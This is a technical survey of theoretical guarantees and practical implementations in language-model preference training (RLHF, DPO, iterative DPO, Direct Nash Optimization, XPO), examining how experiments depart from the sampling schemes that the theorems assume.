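# Theoretical guarantees and practical implementations in preference-alignment algorithms for language models

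## Preference training, exploration and what a guarantee covers

Preference alignment is a stage in training large language models. Developers show a labeller two responses to the same prompt, record which one the labeller prefers, and adjust the model to produce that kind of response more often. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labels are expensive, so researchers look for algorithms that need few of them, and many papers include a theorem that bounds the number. The theorem applies only to the algorithm it specifies, including the sampling scheme, which is the rule for generating the two responses in each comparison. If the paper's experiments use a different rule, they test a different algorithm, and the theorem does not apply to it without a new proof. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based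 Exploration*, describe a related mismatch in some earlier work, where experiments often ran heuristic variants of the algorithm in the proof because its exploration step was an intractable optimisation problem.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In preference training, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model produced by supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers.

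Most of the theory describes the labeller with the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a reward r(x,y), which nobody observes, and the probability that the labeller prefers y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x,y) / [exp r(x,y) + exp r(x,y′)] = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one unit gives 73% and a gap of three units gives 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older idea in the study of choice. Suppose the labeller perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever response then looks better. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choices follow exactly this formula.

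The label probabilities depend only on differences in reward. Adding ten units to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal where zero lies. An algorithm that needs a zero point has to set one. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) set it with a calibration policy, π_cal, and measure each reward relative to the average reward of that policy's responses. The reward range, R_max, is the largest possible difference between two rewards.

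The aim of training is high reward without straying too far from the reference policy. The standard objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the trained policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the responses on which the reward estimate is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The coefficient β is the KL strength, and it is often small: Li and Yan cite values of about 0.01 and 0.02 as the best ones for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. (Some papers put the inverse of β in front of the penalty under the same letter, or call the inverse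 η, so a large parameter in one bound can correspond to a small one in another.)

This objective has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into J. The objective becomes the average of β log Z(x), which does not depend on π, minus β KL(π ‖ π⋆). A divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two arguments coincide, so π⋆ is the unique maximum. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the weight of each response by exp(r/β). With β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7. With β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000.

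Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to enumerate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the sum. Rearranged, the solution reads

r(x,y) = β log[π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. The probability of each label then depends on nothing but the policy and the reference policy. Maximising the likelihood of the observed labels means minimising the DPO loss,

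L(π) = −Σ log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. The older two-stage method fits a separate reward model to the same labels and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO does both jobs in one fit, and the trained policy carries an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref).

The derivation is exact, but the loss sums only over responses that somebody generated and labelled. The probability that the fitted policy gives any other response depends on how the neural network generalises, which is why data collection matters.

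### The online loop and the sampling scheme

In its original form DPO is an offline method. It uses one fixed set of comparisons, ideally between pairs of responses from π_ref. Online RLHF collects new comparisons as the model changes. Round t of the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Generate two responses to it. **The sampling scheme enters here.**
3. Ask the labeller, who may be a person or another model, which response is better, and add the answer to the dataset.
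4. Fit the next policy, π_{t+1}, to all the comparisons so far, with the DPO loss alone or with an extra term that encourages exploration.

The variant that researchers call iterative DPO draws a large batch of pairs from each policy and makes fewer updates.

A pair of policies is a convenient way to write the scheme. Four recur in the literature:

- **(π_t, π_t)**: both responses come from the current policy. Plain online DPO works this way.
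- **(π_t, π_ref)**: the current policy generates one response and the reference policy the other. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved their guarantee for XPO, an online DPO variant with an exploration term, under this scheme.
- **(π_t, π_{t−1})**: the second response comes from the previous round's policy. Li and Yan use this scheme, and so do Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, who extend the theory to penalties other than KL.
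- **(π_t, π_sam)**: the second response comes from a sampler that stays fixed for an interval of many rounds, after which the policy trained in that interval takes its place. SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, has this design.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja et al., 2025) divides schemes for sampling response pairs into symmetric ones, which draw both responses from the same policy, and non-symmetric ones. Its online algorithm is non-symmetric and builds a second policy by tilting the current one towards responses whose reward is still uncertain. In a proof, the sampling scheme determines which reward differences can be estimated from the data, although changing it takes only a line or two of code and can look like an implementation detail.

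### Regret, sample complexity and coverage

Theorems about online learning usually bound the regret,

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1, …, T,

the total shortfall from the best policy over the whole of training. If the regret grows in proportion to T, the policy is not improving. If it grows like √T, the average shortfall per round falls like 1/√T. Sample complexity asks a different question, namely how many comparisons the algorithm needs before it can output a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound gives an answer, because a policy picked at random from the T rounds has an expected shortfall of Regret(T)/T. A regret of 100√T, for example, means that a million comparisons suffice for ε = 0.1. A regret that grows only like log T needs roughly 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε², up to constants and logarithms.

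Those constants can be enormous. The regret bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) grows only logarithmically in T, but it includes a factor of exp(η), where η is the inverse of the KL strength. Two bounds may also measure different quantities. Chen and colleagues measure the shortfall in plain reward, Li and Yan measure it after the KL penalty, and the bound of Wu, Thareja and colleagues applies to the policy that explores, not to the one that exploits what the data have already shown. A faster rate for the penalised objective is therefore not necessarily better than a slower rate for plain reward, as Wu, Thareja and colleagues note when comparing their work with earlier results.

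Coverage measures how much probability the data-generating policy gives to the responses that good policies would produce. The simplest version is the largest value of π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, and a large ratio means poor coverage. The exact solution above caps this ratio at exp(R_max/β), which is a weak cap when β is small. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 0.1. If π_ref produces the better response once in 22,000 attempts, π⋆ produces it half the time. If the training pairs are drawn from π_ref, it takes about 11,000 comparisons, on average, for the better response to appear. Until then, both responses in every pair are the worse one, so the comparisons give no information about which response is better.

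The (π_t, π_t) scheme can get stuck in this way because the current policy starts out as π_ref and nothing moves it away. Researchers call this reliance on a policy's own randomness passive exploration. Xie and colleagues proved that it can fail. For any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem and a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. This is a worst case in which the reference policy almost never generates the right answer, and how often that happens with real prompts is an empirical question.

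*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result for passive exploration. It studies DPO with pairs from the current policy, large batches and no exploration term. For simple log-linear policies, it proves that once the batch size passes a threshold set by coverage, each update produces a policy with better coverage, so the next batch is more informative. The total number of comparisons then scales as coverage times log(1/ε), whereas a learner confined to responses from the initial policy needs coverage times 1/ε². This partly explains why online training does well in practice without deliberate exploration. The result is consistent with that of Xie and colleagues because the batch size still includes the coverage factor, which is exponential in the bad cases.

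### Optimism

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means acting on the highest estimate of reward that is consistent with the data. The policy earns a high reward if that estimate is right, and otherwise the new labels correct the estimate where it was weakest. An optimistic learner cannot neglect a promising response for long, because the reward of a response it has rarely tried remains uncertain, and that uncertainty raises the optimistic estimate.

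One way to implement the idea is to calculate how uncertain each reward is and add a matching amount to the estimate. Wu, Shi and colleagues analyse an algorithm of this type and point out the cost, which is a nontrivial optimisation problem in every round just to obtain the uncertainty. A cheaper way changes the fitting step. In place of the reward function that best explains the labels, the learner picks the one that maximises

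log-likelihood of the labels under r + α max_π J(r, π),

where J(r, π) is the objective from before with r as the reward, and α sets the strength of the optimism. The second term is an exploration bonus. It favours reward functions under which some policy would do very well. Where the labels already fix the rewards, a flattering but false estimate costs too much likelihood, and where they do not, it costs almost nothing. Substituting DPO's implicit reward turns the whole expression into a loss on the policy, which is how bonuses came within reach of ordinary language-model training.

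Unlike a reward observation in ordinary reinforcement learning, a preference label reduces uncertainty only about the difference between two responses' rewards, not about either reward alone. A bonus may direct the current policy towards a response that is uncertain relative to π_cal, but which difference the label measures also depends on the second response. The bonus therefore has to suit the sampling scheme, and a proof for one combination may not hold if either changes.

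### The usual premises

Besides the sampling scheme, a typical theorem has three premises that experiments meet only approximately.

Realisability means that the class of models contains the best policy, or equivalently that the class of reward functions contains the true one. Xie and colleagues call this a minimal assumption, and it may be nearly true for large neural networks, though nobody can check it. Kim and colleagues note that their results still hold, with an additional error term, when the assumption fails.

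The proof also assumes exact optimisation. Its algorithm finds the true minimum of the loss in every round, while the program that runs takes a limited number of gradient steps. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus makes the loss non-convex even for log-linear policies, and they expect optimisation to get harder as β approaches zero. Yet their theorem improves most on passive exploration when β is small. The gap between proof and practice is wider for Wu, Thareja and colleagues, who describe their online algorithm as computationally intractable in practice and run experiments only on the offline one.

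The last premise is that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. This rules out cycles, among other things, in which labellers tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Many experiments use a trained preference model as the labeller, which makes labels cheap and consistent but does not guarantee that they follow the Bradley–Terry model. For instance, if the labeller always picks the response with the higher score, however small the difference, no finite reward range fits its labels.

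These departures are hard to avoid, and theorists throughout machine learning accept similar ones. Experimenters, however, have complete control over the sampling scheme. When they use a scheme other than the one in the theorem, they usually have a reason, such as the compute needed for generation or better results in a trial, and that reason is worth examining.

### Why the second response matters: saturation

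The sigmoid flattens out at both ends, so once one response is much better than another, improving it further hardly changes the chance that it wins.

If the rewards of two responses differ by one unit, the response with the higher reward wins a comparison between them with probability σ(1) = 0.731. After n comparisons, the standard error of the observed win rate is √(0.731 × 0.269/n), or 0.443/√n. If telling the responses apart requires the expected win rate to be two standard errors above 0.5, it takes about 15 comparisons.

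Suppose instead that the two responses are never compared with each other, and each is compared with an opponent five units below the weaker one. The weaker response wins with probability σ(5) = 0.9933 and the stronger with probability σ(6) = 0.9975, so the learner has to detect a difference of 0.0042. By the same criterion, this takes about 2,050 comparisons for each response, or roughly 4,100 in all. Nearly all of these are wins, which carry almost no information, so the evidence comes from the losses, about 14 for the weaker response and 5 for the stronger.

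The same arithmetic for other opponents gives:

| Opponent | Stronger response wins | Weaker response wins | Comparisons needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct comparison) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 15 |
| Level with the weaker response | 0.731 | 0.500 | 67 |
| 2 units below it | 0.953 | 0.881 | 230 |
| 5 units below it | 0.9975 | 0.9933 | 4,100 |
| 10 units below it | 0.99998 | 0.99995 | 600,000 |

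For an opponent d units below the weaker response, with d not too small, the total is close to 27 × e^d, so each further unit multiplies it by about 2.7. Since d can be nearly as large as the reward range, a factor of exp(R_max) appears.

The exponential appears in proofs by a similar route. Statistical arguments control the error in the estimated probability that one response beats another, but the theorem requires a bound on the error in reward. Chen and colleagues show that the reward error is approximately the probability error divided by the slope of the sigmoid at the true reward gap z. That slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so dividing by it multiplies the error by e^z + 2 + e^(−z). An error of 0.001 in probability becomes an error of 0.004 in reward at a gap of zero, and 0.15 at a gap of five. A proof that has to hold for every pair must use the largest gap, z = R_max. Some authors represent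 this factor with a single symbol, such as the constant κ in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), which makes the exponential easy to overlook.

Published bounds often grow faster than the toy calculation, which gives e^d because the noise in the labels shrinks along with the signal. An analysis that treats every label as maximally noisy would give e^(2d). In the theorem for XPO, the shortfall carries a factor of e^(2R_max) and falls like 1/√T, so the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows like e^(4R_max). With R_max = 5, that factor alone is about 500 million. The proof gives only an upper limit, and the experiments worked with far fewer comparisons.

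Real opponents also vary more than the one in the example. A reference policy generates a range of responses, and some of them will be good. If one in twenty is level with the weaker response, those comparisons alone provide enough information after about 1,300 draws, well under 4,100. The (π_t, π_ref) scheme needs many draws when the reference policy almost never produces a competitive answer, which becomes more likely as training improves π_t. Chen and colleagues think this situation is common, and give the example of questions with a single correct answer, where one response beats another nearly every time.

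Researchers have disagreed about whether the exponential dependence on R_max is avoidable. Xie and colleagues called it "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and found it in all earlier guarantees, offline and online. Chen and colleagues traced it to the choice of opponent and proved a bound polynomial in R_max for SE-POPO. The calculation supports the second view, at least for this pair, because the figures in the table range from 15 to 600,000 even though the labeller and the rewards are the same in every row. But the lowest figure assumes that some policy generates both of the good responses. A current policy that has never generated them cannot be used to compare them, whichever scheme supplies its opponent.

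## Iterative DPO: an exploration step too costly to compute, and what replaced it

One way to obtain useful opponents is to compute a separate policy to supply them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analysed a design in which the main policy is the best one according to the labels so far, and a second policy, the enhancer, only supplies the other response in each comparison. The algorithm is called GSHF, after the paper's first title, *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to labellers who do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a public training recipe. Each paper includes a theorem that relies on a second policy nobody can compute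 for a language model, and each uses something simpler in its experiments.

### The uncertainty-seeking second policy

Each round starts by computing the main policy, π_t, which is optimal for the reward function that best fits all the labels so far. This step uses no optimism, and the practical versions can do it with DPO.

The exploration happens in the second policy. Xiong and colleagues work out the case of linear rewards, r(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩, where a known function φ turns each prompt and response into d numbers, or features, and the learner has to find the d weights θ. Comparing y with y′ gives information about θ only along the direction φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′). The algorithm keeps a record of the directions it has covered in a matrix,

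A_t = λI + Σ [φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)] [φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)]ᵀ, summed over past comparisons,

where the small term λI keeps the matrix invertible. Let φ(x,π) be the average features of the responses that π gives to x. Up to scaling, the uncertainty about the reward difference between two policies is

Γ_t(π, π′) = c · E_x √(vᵀ A_t⁻¹ v), with v = φ(x,π) − φ(x,π′),

where c reflects the statistical error in the fitted weights. Suppose there are two features, and past comparisons have contributed a total of 400 to the first diagonal entry of A_t and 4 to the second. A unit difference in the first feature then has an uncertainty of c/20, and a unit difference in the second has c/2, ten times as much.

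The second policy is the π′ that maximises Γ_t(π_t, π′) subject to

β KL(π′ ‖ π_t) ≤ Γ_t(π_t, π′).

The policies that meet this condition form the confidence set. They can differ from the main policy only where the information gained is worth the penalty.

The proof shows why this choice finds what the data lack. Since π_t is optimal for the fitted weights θ̂, its shortfall from the best policy satisfies, with high probability,

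J(π⋆) − J(π_t) = E_x ⟨θ − θ̂, φ(x,π⋆) − φ(x,π_t)⟩ − β KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) ≤ Γ_t(π_t, π⋆) − β KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t).

The left side is never negative, so β KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) is at most Γ_t(π_t, π⋆). This means the best policy belongs to the confidence set, although nobody knows which member it is. The second policy is the member with the highest uncertainty, so its uncertainty is at least as large as the main policy's shortfall. If the main policy is still poor, the next comparisons must cover a direction that the data have left uncertain. With d features, this can happen only about d log d times.

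The guarantee is that after about d log d rounds of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons each, at least one of the main policies lies within ε of the best. A validation set is supposed to identify which one. The total is about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the slope of the sigmoid at a reward gap of B, where B is the assumed limit on the length of θ. The total therefore still depends exponentially on the size of the rewards, but the guarantee no longer requires π_ref to produce good responses.

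The bound is very loose as a prediction. If the features were the 4,096 numbers in the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula would require more than 40 billion comparisons. Dong and colleagues trained such a model on at most 60,000 comparisons.

Ye and colleagues drop both the linear form and the Bradley–Terry model. Their labeller can prefer y to y′ with any probability, and the preferences can form cycles, so there may be no reward to maximise. The goal becomes a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time once the KL penalties are counted. They measure uncertainty about a new pair of policies by the largest disagreement between any candidate preference function and the fitted one on that pair, relative to their disagreement on past data. The second policy maximises this ratio, and the theorem bounds the number of rounds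 by a measure of how often new comparisons can still differ from what past data predict.

### Why nobody can run it on a language model

Γ_t can be computed from a formula when rewards are linear, but a neural network has no fixed φ, and Xiong and colleagues describe uncertainty estimation for general networks as an open problem. Under the general definition, measuring a candidate policy's uncertainty would mean finding another network that agrees with the fitted one on the past comparisons but disagrees with it as much as possible on the policy's responses. This would take a separate training run for each candidate, and the algorithm needs the maximum over every policy in the confidence set, whose boundary also depends on Γ_t. Even with linear rewards, finding the maximum is hard because the function is convex, so it can have many local peaks, and the set of distributions on text is non-convex.

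Approximations exist. Xiong and colleagues mention one, the variance among the scores of five separately trained reward models, as a way to make offline learning more cautious. Picking responses on which such models disagree would have stayed fairly close to the analysed step, but it would have required training the extra models. The experiments instead used a method that needs less computation.

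### Temperature, best-of-n and worst-of-n

The papers reduce the theory to a rule of thumb: make the second policy differ from the main one without moving far from it. Xiong and colleagues point to methods already in use at large companies. Anthropic compared responses from checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Meta, for Llama 2, varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more or less random. Another candidate is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n responses from π_t, scores them and keeps the highest. (The papers call this rejection sampling.)

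Dong and colleagues combine these methods. They draw half the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, score them all with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. They give n = 8 when describing the two policies and 16 responses per prompt when describing data generation, which would fit eight at each temperature.

The distance between best-of-n and the policy it draws from has a simple bound. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by score, and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. If ties are negligible, u is uniform for an ordinary draw. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the percentile of the best one has density n u^(n−1). The divergence is

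KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under this density. Ties only make the divergence smaller. For n = 8 the bound is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20, and for n = 4, the number that Ye and colleagues used, it is 0.64. The worst of n obeys the same bound by symmetry. With n = 8 the best and worst responses lie on average at the 89th and 11th percentiles.

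### What survives the substitution

Best-of-8 also keeps the second policy close to the main policy, but more crudely than in the theorem. In the theorem, the permitted distance shrinks as the uncertainty does, and both policies end up near the best policy. The divergence of best-of-8 from π_t stays at about 1.20 as long as π_t gives varied responses, however much data there is. At β = 0.1, the value in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues, the penalty is 0.12. Once Γ_t falls below 0.12, best-of-8 is outside the confidence set.

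Best-of-n drops the search for uncertainty. It selects responses by score, and a high score does not indicate uncertainty. It also ignores past comparisons, so it would select the same pair whether the labeller had judged a thousand similar pairs or none. In the example with two features, if the score depends mainly on the first, the best and worst responses will differ mainly in the first in every round, while the second remains uncertain. Saturation makes this worse, because the pair with the widest reward gap is also the pair whose label is easiest to predict.

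Best-of-n also doesn't reach far beyond what π_t already generates. It cannot make any response more than n times as likely, because the response must first appear among the n draws. In the earlier example, where the reference policy produces the better response once in 22,000 attempts, best-of-8 would find it about once in 2,750 prompts. This improvement is only a constant factor, and Xie and colleagues note that their exponential worst case for passive exploration also applies to iterative DPO. Lowering the temperature makes rare responses even harder to find. A word that has a 1% chance against a single alternative at temperature 1 has only about a 0.14% chance at 0.7.

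Dong and colleagues nevertheless write that their best-and-worst pairing "enjoys the same theoretical guarantee" as the analysed algorithm, because it chooses both policies jointly to maximise their difference. This looks right for an exact joint maximisation of Γ_t over the confidence set. Both π_t and π⋆ belong to the set, so the chosen pair would be at least as uncertain as the pair (π_t, π⋆), and the rest of the proof would hold. But choosing the best and worst of eight responses maximises the gap in score rather than Γ_t, so the argument does not extend to it.

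Dong and colleagues' recipe also changes the labels, letting the reward model's ranking decide each one without the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Each training pair rests on eight or sixteen evaluations, so the number of pairs understates how much feedback the method uses. This hardly matters when the labeller is a program, but it would matter a great deal with human labellers.

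### The experiments

Most of the results below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against reference answers from GPT-4. The length-controlled version adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Experiment | Second response | Measure | Fine-tuned baseline | Offline DPO | Online method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and colleagues, 3B model | From π_ref | Labeller's reward | 0.27 | 2.15 | 2.67 |
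| Ye and colleagues, 7B model | Best of 4 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.63% | 9.33% | 17.67% |
| Dong and colleagues, 8B model | Worst of 8, against best of 8 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 10.2% | 22.5% | 31.3% |

Xiong and colleagues' smallest experiment is the one closest to a theorem. They left out the exploring policy and drew the second response from π_ref. A separate theorem in their paper covers this scheme, provided that an offline dataset already has good coverage. Offline DPO and the online method each had 77,000 comparisons, but the online method collected 52,000 of its own during training. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts and ties counted as half, the online model scored 65% against offline DPO. This is good evidence that fresh data helps for a fixed number of labels, but it can't show that seeking uncertainty helps, because the run didn't include it.

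Best-of-8 appears only in their larger test, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its length-controlled win rate overtook offline DPO's in the second of three iterations and finished at 24.17%. A stronger reward model and a better prompt set later raised it to 34.79%.

Ye and colleagues trained their main policy with IPO, a relative of DPO that does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences, and used a knockout tournament to pick the best of four responses. The policy scored nearly twice as high as offline IPO, which scored 9.36%. But the offline methods had only one comparison per prompt, and a tournament among four responses takes three, so part of the gain may come from the extra feedback.

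In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the choice of reward model for labelling responses mattered as much as online training. Iterative DPO scored 8.8 points higher than offline DPO. Replacing their reward model with an older one, which had a stronger bias towards long responses, lowered the score by 10.6 points. Penalising long responses raised the score from 31.3% to 38.1% but lowered the result on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 29.1 to 22.1.

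None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the second policy. To test exploration, one would fix the number of rounds and the amount of feedback, then compare best-of-8 with two ordinary draws from π_t, or with pairs on which several reward models disagree.

### Motivation and evidence

The papers present the theory as a guide to design. Ye and colleagues call their practical choices reasonable approximations and argue that the division of labour between the two policies made them possible. Because the second policy does the exploring, the main policy needs no optimistic bonus and can be trained with ordinary methods. Dong and colleagues conclude more cautiously that rejection sampling "seems to be a good heuristic exploration strategy" and that better ones may exist.

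Xie and colleagues later reused the training pipeline of Dong and colleagues for their XPO experiments, but they class that method with DPO variants based on "passive or heuristic exploration". They also list the algorithm of Ye and colleagues among those "not feasible to faithfully implement". That is a fair description of the algorithm in the theorem, but in the November 2024 version of their paper, which postdates XPO, Ye and colleagues do train language models and report the results shown in the table. Xie and colleagues' objection that some online methods "do not update the language model" refers to different work, by Dwaracherla and colleagues.

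Chen and colleagues' complaint that earlier experiments ran heuristic variants is accurate here. The theory may well have suggested the asymmetric design, and the recipe works. But best-of-8 could improve a model by showing it clearer examples of good and bad responses, whether or not seeking uncertainty helps, so the win rates are little evidence about the theorem. Some later papers instead closed the gap between theory and practice by proving guarantees for simpler samplers.

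### Direct Nash Optimization

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also states a theoretical and a practical algorithm separately, and gives a reason for each change. In the theoretical version, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against the current policy. The algorithm computes this reward for every possible response and fits the next policy to the differences between rewards. The average of the policies over all rounds converges to a Nash policy. The practical version estimates win rates from a few samples with GPT-4 as judge, adds a GPT-4 response to the candidates, keeps only pairs with a clear winner and trains on them with the DPO loss. The main difference is the training target, because the theorem on each round's fitting error already allows any pair of samplers and accounts for a poor choice through a coverage coefficient. Win rates lie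 between 0 and 1, so the target preference probability in the theoretical loss is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, while the DPO loss pushes the probability towards 1. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the rewards. They acknowledge that rescaling worsens the sample complexity, and filter for wide margins to reduce this effect. Their 7-billion-parameter model went from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

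*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements the practical version and states that it "does not inherit these guarantees". Over three iterations, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. In ablations, varying the number of responses drawn from the current policy between one and seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, with no trend. Removing the responses of the teacher model, GPT-4o, lowered it by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes. These are single runs, and GPT-4o was also the judge, so it may have favoured a student that imitated it. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the factor-of-n limit on best-of-n, since extra draws from π_t mostly repeat what it already does, while a teacher can supply responses that π_t would almost never generate.

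## XPO: proved with one sampling scheme, run with another

XPO explores through an extra term in the DPO loss, so it needs no separate exploring policy. The second response in each comparison comes from the reference policy, which is always available. A laboratory could therefore run the algorithm in the theorem almost as written. Xie and colleagues trained language models with XPO in their May 2024 preprint, but according to an appendix, they drew both responses from the current policy, a scheme they warn against in the same paper.

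### How online DPO gets stuck

The case for an exploration term rests on the two-response problem mentioned earlier, in which online DPO fails. The responses are *a*, with reward 1, and *b*, with reward ½. The reference policy generates *a* with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 520 at β = 0.02 and 1 in 270,000 at β = 0.01. The learner chooses between only two policies, π_ref and the optimum π⋆.

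Training starts from π_ref, so both responses in the first pair are almost certainly *b*. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. When the responses are identical, this difference is zero under every policy, so both policies fit the label equally well. The proof breaks the tie in favour of π_ref, and gradient descent would also stay there because the loss's gradient is zero. The next pair is then just as likely to be two copies of *b*.

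The chance that *a* has still not appeared after T rounds is at least (1 − 2ε)^T. This stays above ¼ for as long as T ≤ 1/(2ε), which is the ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds given earlier. All this time the learner misses an easy gain. Switching entirely to *a* would raise the reward by almost ½ and cost a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, so π_ref falls short of the best policy by at least about 3/8. (The proposition claims only 1/8.)

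The ICLR 2025 version by Xie and colleagues adds a second example to show that online DPO can fail with any reference policy. Given any π_ref over K responses, they assign a reward of 1 to the response that π_ref generates least often and 0 to the rest. That response has a probability of at most 1/K, and online DPO can miss it for K/2 rounds. The result holds for K up to exp(1/(8β)), so the longest failure is the same as before.

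In both examples π_t stays equal to π_ref, so (π_t, π_t) and (π_t, π_ref) generate the same data. The failure is a reason to add a bonus, but not to prefer one sampling scheme over the other.

### The algorithm and its bonus

In round t, XPO draws a prompt x_t, a response y_t from π_t and a second response y′_t from π_ref. The labeller compares them, and the next policy is the one that minimises

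α Σ log π(y′_i|x_i) + L(π), summed over rounds i = 1, …, t,

where L is the DPO loss on all the comparisons so far. After T rounds the algorithm returns the best of its policies, which validation data can identify.

The first term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy generated. It may look like a penalty on familiar answers, but it is a form of optimism. Any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref can be written as π_ref exp(f/β)/Z_f, where f is a reward function for which that policy is optimal. Taking logarithms gives

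β log[π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] = f(x,y′) − β log Z_f(x).

By the derivation of the exact solution above, β log Z_f is the highest value of the objective J that any policy could reach if f were the true reward. Averaging over responses from π_ref gives

β E[log π(y′|x)] = constant − ( max J under f − average of f over π_ref ).

Making the left side smaller makes the bracket larger, so the bonus favours policies whose implicit reward implies a high achievable value relative to the average reward of the reference policy's responses. The bonus is the earlier optimistic term α max J, with π_ref as the calibration policy.

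In the two-response example, the DPO loss is the same for both policies after a first pair of two *b*'s, so only the bonus separates them. At β = 0.02, log π_ref(b) is about −0.002 and log π⋆(b) is about −18.75, so any positive α makes π⋆ the minimiser. XPO finds the best policy after one round, whereas online DPO may need hundreds. With more responses, many bad policies would also avoid *b*, and the learner would have to try them and rule them out.

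### The guarantee

Besides realisability and exact optimisation, the theorem assumes that |log(π/π_ref)| ≤ V_max/β for every policy in the class and every response. V_max bounds the size of the implicit rewards. Xie and colleagues expect it to be comparable to R_max for simple log-linear policies.

The theorem uses coverability, C_cov, instead of coverage by π_ref. C_cov is the smallest number C for which some distribution μ gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. The learner does not have to know μ or sample from it. C_cov equals the sum, over responses, of the largest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, averaged over prompts. In the two-response example, π⋆ puts probability near 1 on *a* and π_ref puts probability near 1 on *b*, so C_cov is about 2 for any β. If μ had to be π_ref, the smallest C could be as large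 as exp(V_max/β).

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Infinite classes need a standard extension. The bound contains no factor of exp(1/β), the factor that online DPO cannot avoid in the worst case. The theorem also fixes the bonus strength in advance:

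α = c · β / [(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max)] · √( log(|Π|T/δ) / (T C_cov) ),

with c a constant.

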